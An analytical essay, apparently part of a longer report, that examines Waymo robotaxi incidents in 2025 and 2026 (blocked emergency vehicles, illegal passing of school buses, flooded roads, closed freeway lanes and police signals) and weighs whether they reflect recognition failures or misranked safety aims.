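A natural objection is that the Waymo cars were not behaving safely at all, because a car that blocks an ambulance can cause a death without touching anyone. The evidence for this is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself and the emergency services.

The fire department recorded three cases of Waymo cars obstructing emergency vehicles. At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way, and firefighters had to move it to let other units through. This was more than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes, so the backlog may not have been the cause. Just after 5 p.m. a stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. At about 5:40 another blocked a fire engine or similar unit on its way to a working fire near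 Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher who had called Waymo was still on hold at 5:53. The filing does not report how the delays affected the patient or the fire.

The phone line for emergency services had become a second bottleneck. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The line had failed before, during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without getting an effective response.

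Across the city, SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because ending the rides did not by itself clear the streets. SFMTA cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything and that it can't easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. The total is therefore rough, but the fire department's three cases are specific enough to serve as evidence without it.

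The objection is correct about the harm, because keeping clear of an ambulance counts as a safety constraint and some of the cars violated it. The cost function described earlier has no term for being in the way, so a simulation that used it would rate a city full of stalled robotaxis as perfectly safe.

But the objection does not show that safety failed in the power cut while competence stayed intact. A car waiting for confirmation failed both to finish its trip and to clear the road because nobody had answered its request. Both kinds of performance got worse together, as expected under the competence-gap hypothesis, although the missing competence was largely that of the people and systems behind the cars. A priority failure would require evidence that a car had recognised the ambulance and could have moved aside, but stayed put to serve some other aim. Waymo has not published what the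 car in front of the ambulance had detected, so a priority failure remains possible in that one case.

The danger also grows with the size of the fleet, because hundreds of cars hesitating at dark signals can close the routes that emergency crews need. Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. SFMTA asks companies to scale their emergency plans with the number of cars and rehearse them with the city. In an earthquake, the cars might have to clear evacuation routes without remote help, among people who could be lying in the road. They would have to decide for themselves when it was safe to move, which Cruise's car got wrong.

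## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers behind it must stop and stay stopped until the signals end, and on an undivided road so must oncoming drivers. In autumn 2025, school districts in Atlanta and Austin found Waymo's robotaxis passing such buses. Many of the cars stopped correctly but drove on before the signals ended. In San Francisco that December, the company's cars made the opposite mistake of stopping and waiting too long.

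NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October in response to a news report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car that approached the right side of a bus from a side street and stopped. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the bus's other side. The incident prompted Austin's school district to search its own camera footage, and it found more incidents.

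### Two aims in conflict

Waymo set out its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed in December.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases software that predicts other road users' intentions in a new way |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then drives on |
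| 25 September to 14 November | Police issue the 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such events find the fault |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides not to wait for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | A hotfix (an out-of-schedule update) reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
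| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which lists no collisions |

The software was designed to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on and to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Both requirements predated the August release, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

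Waymo gives no example of such a forecast. Perhaps the software predicted that the bus could pull out at any moment into the space where the Waymo had stopped. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this forecast makes no sense at a real bus stop, because the bus won't leave until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals.

A small model shows how a change in forecasting could bring out a fault that was already there. Suppose the software estimates a probability $m$ that it is impeding a priority vehicle. Impeding one carries a penalty $W$, and driving on while a school bus has its signals out carries a penalty $L$. The car then leaves when

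$$mW > L$$

With invented values of 10 for $W$ and 4 for $L$, the car stays stopped until $m$ passes 0.4. If the old forecasts almost never passed 0.4 beside a school bus, nobody would have noticed that $L$ was too small until the new forecasts went higher. Waymo has not published its method, which may use fixed rules instead of penalties, but the same problem can occur if one rule overrides another.

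Better forecasts would fix this by bringing $m$ back down, or a much larger $L$ would fix it by keeping the car still whatever the forecast. Waymo describes the second fix when it writes that, with the update, the system "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles over appropriately remaining stationary".

### How good is the evidence for a priority failure?

This is the best case so far because, by Waymo's own account, it meets all four conditions. The car had recognised the bus well enough to stop or start stopping for it. The safe action was to do nothing, which is about the easiest manoeuvre there is. The car moved anyway, and Waymo has named the aim that took priority. It then drove on without hitting anyone, with its sensors and collision avoidance working.

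The constraint also seems to have held most of the time, unlike Uber's rule against emergency braking. Waymo has not published how many stopped buses its cars meet. But if each of the roughly 200 cars in Austin met just one every school day, they would meet about 1,000 a week, compared with the 1.5 violations a week the district was recording.

Still, the evidence is mixed, because the software also misread the scene. The car was not really holding up a bus that had stopped to load children. Someone who favours the competence-gap hypothesis could correctly say that this misreading contributed to the violations, and that the same ranking of aims did no visible harm with the old forecasts. But the ranking was wrong whatever the forecast, because a driver who really is in a school bus's way still has to wait for the signals to end. The crash-free violations needed both faults, and Waymo's remedy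 targeted the ranking.

The aim that overrode a more important limit was to keep out of other vehicles' way, not to finish the trip. That is also awkward for the safety-specific hypothesis, because keeping out of the way is partly a safety rule itself, as the ambulance held up in San Francisco showed.

The shift happened inside the software, when the planner began to receive forecasts unlike those it had worked with before. School buses are common in Austin on weekday mornings, and they did not start behaving differently in August. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns of a similar problem, in which better models are paired with biased scoring, but here the new forecasts were apparently worse around school buses.

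### Violations that the recall does not explain

Koopman doesn't believe the recall report covers everything in the videos. In many of them, he writes, the Waymo car did not visibly stop or slow down, and in at least one it stopped only when it was almost past the bus. When a car did stop and then go, it generally wasn't moving to unblock anything. Others who have seen the footage describe similar behavior. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school* reports that several cars kept accelerating past buses while students were getting on and off. The district's head of transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and some did not stop at all.

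Some of the violations may have had causes other than the fault Waymo recalled. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the school district's 20 November letter to Waymo, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's violations were not linked to it, either because they had another cause or because nobody had matched a citation to them. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), so at least 13 violations across the two cities were not linked to the fault.

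Waymo gave a different explanation for the Atlanta incident that started the inquiry. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the company said that the bus was blocking a driveway the Waymo car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. That would be a recognition failure. The explanation is plausible for the moment when the car stopped, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus and a school bus carries its red lights at the front and back. It is less plausible a few seconds later, when the car was passing in front of the bus and had already driven past the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them.

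Waymo's later actions suggest that its cars had some trouble recognising the buses' signals. Koopman quotes a company statement that mentions working with the district on "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh says Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot in early December and tested them for four hours on seven buses from different manufacturers. This work would not have been necessary if the only problem were that a car detected the signals and left anyway. Feldman and colleagues found that flashing lights can confuse object detectors, but nobody has shown that this happened to Waymo's software.

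So there were probably at least two faults, and we can't tell how many violations each one caused. A car that never slows down has most likely failed to detect the signals, although its planner could also have chosen to pass before the car began to brake. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each incident and describe how it detects and classifies stopped school buses. Waymo's answers would settle much of this, but they are not public.

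Koopman speculates about a third possibility, that Waymo had switched to end-to-end machine learning and was finding the resulting system hard to correct in unusual cases. Waymo's own account describes a separate change to prediction, which suggests a more modular system.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The incident on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the whole fleet had received the fix, had yet another cause. The NTSB reconstructed it from video. Just before eight on a clear, dry morning, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

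The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, this time in the lane next to the Waymo. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans.

There is no sign of a priority failure here. The car stopped when it was uncertain, sent a person the relevant question, and moved only after receiving the wrong answer. It did have some difficulty with recognition, since it needed help to interpret strobing lights and two stop arms in full daylight.

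Nobody has published what the worker saw or why they answered "No". Four drivers had just passed the bus, which might have made it look inactive, but that is a guess.

The design gave one person's answer a lot of weight. Suppose that the car was 95% sure that the signals were on, and that remote workers wrongly say "No" for one active bus in 100 and correctly say "No" for 99 inactive buses in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

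$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

A one-in-six chance is far too high to justify driving past children. If the car had been only 50% sure, the same answer from the worker would have lowered the chance to 1%. It is unknown whether Waymo's software combines the answer with its own estimate in this way or just does what the worker says.

Asking for help was also less useful here than at a dark traffic signal. A signal without power can stay dark for hours, so a car has to find some way across. A school bus normally turns off its lights and leaves within a minute or two, so a car in doubt can wait, and would need help only if the bus turned out to be parked.

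The NTSB's account is preliminary. The agency is investigating this incident together with the others in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. It does not appear to have published a probable cause for any of them.

### Did the fix work?

Five of the 19 violations in the district's letter came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the updates had not worked, but the cars involved may not have had the hotfix yet. It reached the cars gradually until 17 November, and the latest of the 19 violations that NewsNation reports was on 14 November.

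The later incidents are harder to excuse. Austin recorded one on 1 December and had counted a total of 24 by mid-January. That makes five more in five to six school weeks, allowing for holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been about eight. The drop could be real, but even with no improvement, a count of five or fewer would still occur nearly 20% of the time.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's statement in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents identified in the first inquiry happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. Opening a recall query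 does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed, though the query can end with the agency asking for another recall.

A majority of the incidents came after the update, but that period was also much longer. Schools were open for roughly 13 weeks between the start of term and 17 November 2025, and for about 35 weeks between then and the opening of the query. Even if the update had halved the weekly rate, most of the incidents would still have come after it. The fleet was also growing, and more people were looking for violations.

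Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is better evidence for the company's present software than for the recall. If the incidents did stop in March, most of them must have happened either in the 13 weeks before the November update or in the roughly 14 school weeks between the update and the end of March, and NHTSA puts the majority in the second period. That would mean the update did little and something Waymo changed later stopped the incidents. But a car can pass a stopped school bus without being cited, so the incidents may have continued after March.

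If the update did rank staying still above keeping out of the way, and cars still passed stopped school buses afterward, then the priority failure can't have been the whole problem. The January incident shows another way the same violation can happen, and missed signals would be a third.

Waymo could have restricted its cars' operation at any point. Austin's school district had asked it to keep them off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. Waymo declined and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, said it believed its fixes were sufficient. Koopman suggests narrower restrictions, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The advantage of the second is that the car would not need to read the bus's signals, so it would not have needed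 to ask anything on 12 January.

### Are human drivers any better?

Waymo's main defence is that human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally, which is true. Education Week (2026) cites an estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States, and the five other drivers on East Oltorf Street are examples. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall, and the company said in December 2025 that its updated cars did better than human drivers in such situations.

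Austin is a good place to compare Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers because cameras on all 519 of the district's school buses record violations by both. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Koopman compares violations per vehicle. Waymo had about 200 cars in the city and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. He estimates about one for every 100 vehicles for everyone else, which makes Waymo's rate about 12 times as high.

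This comparison is too harsh, because a robotaxi drives far more miles than a private car. When NHTSA opened its first inquiry, it estimated that about 2,000 Waymo vehicles were driving two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. An ordinary American car covers perhaps 230. Per mile, the robotaxis' violation rate was only about three times the human rate. But Waymo's 24 violations took place over about five months, and if the 7,000 human ones cover a whole school year, the ratio rises to about six. Counting only the weeks after the November fix lowers it to between two and four.

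These figures are crude. Robotaxis do much of their driving at night, when there are no school buses to pass, so comparing violations per mile makes them look safer. But the district had gone back through its footage with Waymo in mind after the Atlanta incident, and may have caught a larger share of the company's violations than of everyone else's. The right comparison is violations per stopped bus encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters in December 2025, but nobody has published it. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers at this therefore has no public support, and the Austin data up to January suggest the opposite.

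Koopman also argues that people learn faster. He quotes a district police official who said that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only about one car in 100 gets caught in a given period, nearly everyone would avoid a second violation even if they had learned nothing from the first. Hafezizadeh gives better evidence, reporting that the district saw 10,000 to 12,000 passes a year before the current camera programme began in 2024.

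None of this is direct evidence for either hypothesis. A human driver who sees the stop arm and drives past it because they are late for work has committed a clear priority failure. Human drivers often do this, but that doesn't make the same violation a competence gap in a robotaxi.

### The collisions that did not happen

Waymo also argues in its defence that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses, and that they hit nobody. It points to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians as well. The lack of collisions is very weak evidence of good collision avoidance, because nearly all of the 42 million passes by human drivers also end without one. A few dozen passes would probably have ended safely however good or bad the cars' collision avoidance was.

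School buses have stop arms because the bus hides children from other drivers. Better sensors can't detect a child through the bus either. A car passing at 25 mph needs about eight metres to stop even if it brakes hard the instant a child appears, and a child who steps out from in front of the bus may be much closer than that.

A crash in California shows the limits of collision avoidance, although it didn't involve a stopped school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision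 with Student*. If so, the collision avoidance worked rather well, but the car still hit the child, who had minor injuries.

One of the Austin videos suggests that a car can have one of the two kinds of safety without the other. The district's letter describes a Waymo car that drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The car did not hit the student, who was visible, but it broke a rule that also protects children who might still be hidden behind the bus.

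## Floodwater, closed freeways and police signals: Waymo's recalls of 2026

When Waymo recalled its cars over school buses, it said which aim had taken priority over the rule. It filed at least four more recalls in 2026: one over flooded roads in May, one over closed freeways in June, and two on 19 November, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Their causes are harder to establish. Waymo did not explain why the car in the flood recall drove on after detecting the hazard. For the June recall, it cited a competing aim "and/or" a recognition failure. Several of the remedies also kept cars away from the hazard without changing how they would handle it.

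### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. Waymo reported that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo's recall covered all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles.

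The San Antonio car detected the floodwater before driving into it, so a failure to detect the water can't explain what happened. By contrast, the Teslas that hit fire engines may have detected them too late, and Uber's software in Tempe had no reason to brake until it predicted a collision. The San Antonio car slowed down, so the detection had evidently reached the part of the software that sets the speed. The fault must have come later, either in estimating the water's depth or in choosing a response.

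The car could probably have stopped. From 40 mph, moderate braking of 3 m/s² stops a car in about 53 metres. Waymo has not published how far away the water was when the car detected it, so the car may have had less room than that. But the company describes the defect as slowing without stopping after detecting water, which suggests that the problem wasn't a lack of stopping distance.

Waymo left the entry for the cause blank, so any explanation of the choice is inference. One clue is that the defect affects only "higher speed roadways". Stopping in a traffic lane is more dangerous on a fast road because the driver behind may not react in time. Software that accounts for this risk would be less likely to stop at 40 mph than at 25. If that is what happened, one safety aim took priority over another, much as it did beside the school buses.

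The other likely difficulty is judging depth. Cameras and laser scanners mostly detect the surface of muddy water, so a few inches over a dip in the road can look much like two feet. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle but helps much less in a flood, where the water is just as deep for a slow car. A car that can't tell the two apart may slow down as it would for a puddle, because puddles are far more common.

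Whether that choice is wrong depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose one stop in 1,000 on such a road leads to a rear-end collision. If one alarm in 200 is a real flood, a car that always stopped would cause one collision for every five floods it avoided, which is probably worth it. If only one alarm in 20,000 is real, the same car would cause 20 collisions for every flood it avoided.

This may be why Waymo did not program its cars to stop at every such detection. It had changed the ranking of aims for school buses across its fleet within three weeks of deciding to. For flooding, it acted on the day of the incident to restrict where and when the cars could drive, but it was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. NHTSA told it to file an amended report once it could describe that remedy. The delay suggests that the cars could not distinguish floods from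 wet roads well enough to act on every alarm, which would make this largely a competence gap. This is weak evidence, though, because a new rule for stopping in fast traffic also takes time to test.

The interim restrictions used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Waymo called them "additional", so it presumably already had some restrictions, which had not kept the car in San Antonio off the flooded road. About a month later, floodwater caught several cars in Atlanta, and Waymo paused its service there. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that one car needed recovery and that Waymo described a handful of others as temporarily waylaid. It is unclear whether the cars drove into the water or the water rose around them. They may also have been on slower roads, which the restrictions did not cover.

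### Thirteen cars in closed construction zones

That spring, Waymo's cars behaved much like the imagined robotaxi in the first section, which drove between cones onto a closed freeway ramp. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, describes 13 cases in two places.

In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing these cases on 20 April, the day of the flood in San Antonio. It restricted freeway driving until the company had taken steps that included improving the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where crews were working. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*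 reports no collisions or injuries in any of the 13 cases.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, then accelerated to about 70 mph in the construction lane. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes police chasing a car, possibly the same one, that sped through a construction zone with a couple on board.

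### What "and/or" leaves open

In the report NHTSA published, Waymo attributes the Bay Area cases to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. For the Phoenix cases, Waymo says only that the cars did not recognise the signs.

News reports tended to keep only half of the phrase. Transport Topics attributed the Bay Area cases to wrong priorities, while Insurance Journal wrote that the cars had failed to recognise the closures. The original wording could mean either fault, both in the same car, or different faults in different cars. It may also mean that Waymo couldn't tell. The version NHTSA published in June has the same wording as the one from July, so Waymo had not settled on a narrower explanation even after updating the whole fleet.

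A car can enter a construction zone in order to avoid hazards, because a closed lane has hardly any traffic in it. If other vehicles are crowding the car at a merge, software that compares only the risk of hitting something will rate the closed lane as the safest on the freeway. The formula used earlier to illustrate the utility pole collision, $C = T + pD$, would give a path through the cones a low $C$, because $p$, the probability of hitting an object, is close to zero. The closure itself doesn't raise $C$ unless the designers add a term for it.

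American guidance lets crews space cones along a closed lane at up to two feet for every mph of the speed limit, or about 40 metres apart on a 65 mph freeway, which leaves plenty of room for a car to get through. Cars that passed between them without a reported collision had probably detected the cones, at least as objects to avoid, but the software may not have recognised that a row of cones closes the lane behind it. An observer at the roadside could not tell whether a car had treated the cones as scattered obstacles, which would be a recognition failure, or had registered the closure and gone through to get away from a truck, which would be a priority failure.

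The car's speed afterwards doesn't settle it either. Slade's car was going 70 mph, which suggests that it hadn't recognised the construction zone, since it should have slowed down if it had. But the old software may have had no rule for slowing down in construction zones on freeways. Waymo's later update made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one.

The remedy is better evidence because, besides improving recognition, it changed the software to "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". Waymo had little reason to change the priorities unless something was wrong with them, so the software probably did contain a priority fault. But that doesn't show how many of the seven cars drove through the cones because of it. The evidence is weaker than in the school-bus recall, where Waymo linked 12 citations to a specific conflict between two aims.

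As with the school buses, the competing aim was to avoid a more familiar kind of danger, so the car was not giving up safety to finish the trip. Someone who favours the safety-specific hypothesis could still say that the car broke a rule about closed lanes while the rest of its driving remained competent.

### The June fix and the return of the problem

Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, began returning them to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. All 3,871 vehicles in the recall used its fifth-generation system. Besides the changes to recognition, ranking and speed, the update improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, and allowed remote assistance to do more if a car entered one.

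Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo should have investigated thoroughly after the first Phoenix case on 11 April instead of waiting for more. Koopman counts freeway closures as the third problem, after flooding and school buses, where more incidents followed a quick fix. That description fits the freeway cases well, since seven cars entered closed lanes after the April measures. It fits the flooding less well, because Waymo decided on that recall four days after the San Antonio incident and before the trouble in Atlanta.

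Events in the autumn made Koopman's criticism look stronger. There were eight more cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall report that Wilkins quotes. On 6 November Waymo made an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

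California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department found that repeated entries into zones where people were working posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A department spokesperson said the new incidents had followed corrective actions taken after those in May. By 18 November Waymo had stopped freeway rides nationwide, about a year after it first offered them to the public. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). There were again no collisions or injuries. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

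The timing is puzzling. Accounts of the recall list no cases between 25 June, when the cars returned to freeways, and 1 October. If cases had been equally likely on each of the 138 days up to 9 November, the chance of all of them falling in the last 40 would be about one in 70,000, counting the three cars near Burlingame as one occasion and the other eight cases separately. If those eight also came in groups, making four occasions in all, the chance would be about one in 140.

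The June fix may have worked for a while before something changed. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system. The June recall left that system out because those cars could not yet drive on freeways without a driver. New vehicles, new software or more freeway driving could each have brought the problem back. Alternatively, Waymo may have begun its count on 1 October and not listed earlier cases.

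These later cases make recognition look more important than it did in May. A ranking can be corrected with one larger penalty or a stricter rule, although a first attempt might not go far enough. Recognition has to work for every arrangement of cones, barrels, signs and parked trucks that a road crew might set up, often at night. A car with a perfect ranking will still enter a closed lane if its software has classified the lane as open. Wilkins also quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting the California regulator but linking to the recall report. Whichever the source, the description includes no competing aim, so it fits a competence gap better than June's "and/or" wording did.

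### An officer hidden from view

The companion recall of 19 November, which followed a collision, concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer and set off again. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

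On that reading, the car did the harder part, which was to recognise the signal and obey it, but it stopped treating the instruction as in force once it could no longer see the person who gave it. Uber's software in Tempe had a related fault: it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. In both cases the software stopped using information it already had and still needed. A competing aim isn't necessary to explain that, so it looks more like a recognition failure than a priority failure, though Waymo has not published what the software was tracking.

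Even a brief gap in the car's view of the officer can be dangerous. A 12-metre bus moving at 15 mph takes nearly two seconds to pass a given point. If the software let the officer's instruction to stop lapse after one second, a waiting car could start moving while the bus was still crossing in front of it. Keeping the instruction in force indefinitely is also a problem, because the officer may have walked away without releasing the car, which would then block the intersection as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

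A stopped school bus is easier for software to handle than a police hand signal, because the bus keeps its lights on and its stop arms out for the whole stop. A hand signal lasts only a moment, so the software has to remember it afterward. It also overrides signals that the car can still detect, such as a green light.

### The police car weaving across the freeway

The day after the three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, another Waymo car tried to get past the California Highway Patrol on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back so that crews ahead can remove debris or deal with a crash. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

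Nothing published shows what the software recognised. It presumably detected the police cars, because it steered around them, but it may have classified them as slow vehicles behaving erratically, which a driver would normally want to pass. It may also have identified them as police and given more weight to making progress, or moved over because drivers are supposed to make way for emergency vehicles. In June, Waymo improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but the change applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have helped on an open freeway.

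Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, argues that the incident shows how much of driving is social behaviour rather than rule-following. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but still slowed down and stayed behind the police car. This favours the competence-gap hypothesis, since on this view the robotaxi did not understand what the police were trying to do.

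However, Hogan's reaction suggests that full understanding isn't necessary. A driver who doesn't know why a police car is swerving ahead with its lights on can still decide not to overtake it. Waymo could give its cars the same default, with an exception for police cars parked at the roadside. This would work even in police manoeuvres new to the software.

### Ten thousand construction zones a day

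When Waymo paused freeway driving in May, it told FOX Business that its vehicles navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. The 13 cases in the June recall took place over 38 days, from 11 April to 18 May. At 10,000 times a day, the cars would have driven through construction zones 380,000 times in that period and failed about once in every 29,000.

That rate is almost certainly too favorable, because the 10,000 includes construction zones on city streets, where a car may only have to steer around a trench. The failure rate depends almost entirely on how often a car came to a closed freeway lane or ramp that it had to stay out of, and Waymo has not published that number.

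| Share of the 10,000 that were freeway closures | Freeway closures met in 38 days | Failure rate with 13 failures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 380,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 1% | 3,800 | 1 in 290 |
| 0.1% | 380 | 1 in 29 |
| 0.01% | 38 | 1 in 3 |

Waymo restricted freeway driving from 20 April, which would push the true number of closures down further. The autumn figures have the same problem. Eleven cases in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November work out to one failure in about 36,000 construction zones. That looks slightly better than the spring rate, but the fleet had grown, and nobody has published how much freeway driving it did in either period.

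The missing number also affects the choice between the two hypotheses. If the cars failed at one freeway closure in several thousand, they could clearly recognise closures and nearly always obeyed them, so it would be worth looking for an aim that occasionally took priority. If they failed at one in three, they had never really learned to handle freeway closures, and their good record in city construction zones would be little evidence of how they perform on freeways.

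Even an average could mislead, because the failures came in clusters. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in one day. If all seven did so at the same closure and no other Waymo passed it, the fleet failed there every time, but if 200 others drove past correctly, the layout was only slightly confusing. Waymo's logs would show which is closer to the truth. Simulation tests that include construction zones don't have this problem, because the researchers know how many closures each system encounters.

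### Keeping cars away from the hazard

Most of Waymo's responses to floods and freeway closures in 2026 were wholly or partly scope restrictions.

| Date (2026) | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Keep cars off fast roads when and where floods are likely | Floodwater caught several cars in Atlanta in May |
| From 20 April | Restrict freeway driving until awareness of closures improves | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
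| 19 May | Stop freeway driving | Freeway rides resumed on 25 June |
| 16 to 29 June | Update the software and identify planned closures in advance | Eight cases from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November | Reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
| 11 to 18 November | Stop freeway driving, first in California and then nationwide | Still in force in late November |

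The word "exposure" suggests that the 6 November update worked at least partly by routing cars elsewhere, though Waymo may also have changed how the cars drive.

A scope restriction is a legitimate safety measure. Every automated driving system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, and sensible people also stay off the roads in a flood. The restriction of 20 April took effect on the day of the incident, much sooner than any software change could have. But a restriction works only if the company can tell in advance where the hazard will be. Road agencies schedule many freeway closures, so Waymo can put those on its maps. It gets no such notice of a flash flood or a traffic break. Each of the narrower restrictions in the table missed some cases. Stopping all freeway driving avoids this on freeways, but it also eliminates every freeway trip.

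A restriction also makes the incident count harder to interpret, because a lower count alone doesn't show whether the cars drive better or meet the hazard less often. In the earlier formula for the failure rate, $p(1-q)$, better driving raises $q$, the chance that a car handles the hazard correctly, while a scope restriction lowers $p$, the share of trips that meet it. The difference matters when the fleet grows. If a restriction removes 80% of the encounters and the fleet then grows fivefold, weekly failures return to their original number, because each car is no better at handling a closure than before.

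For the same reason, these remedies are almost no evidence of whether recognition or priorities were at fault. Keeping a car away from floods works equally well whether the car can't judge depth or gives too much weight to the danger of stopping. The June update is the main exception because it changed recognition and priorities directly, but it changed both at once, which makes it hard to tell which was at fault.

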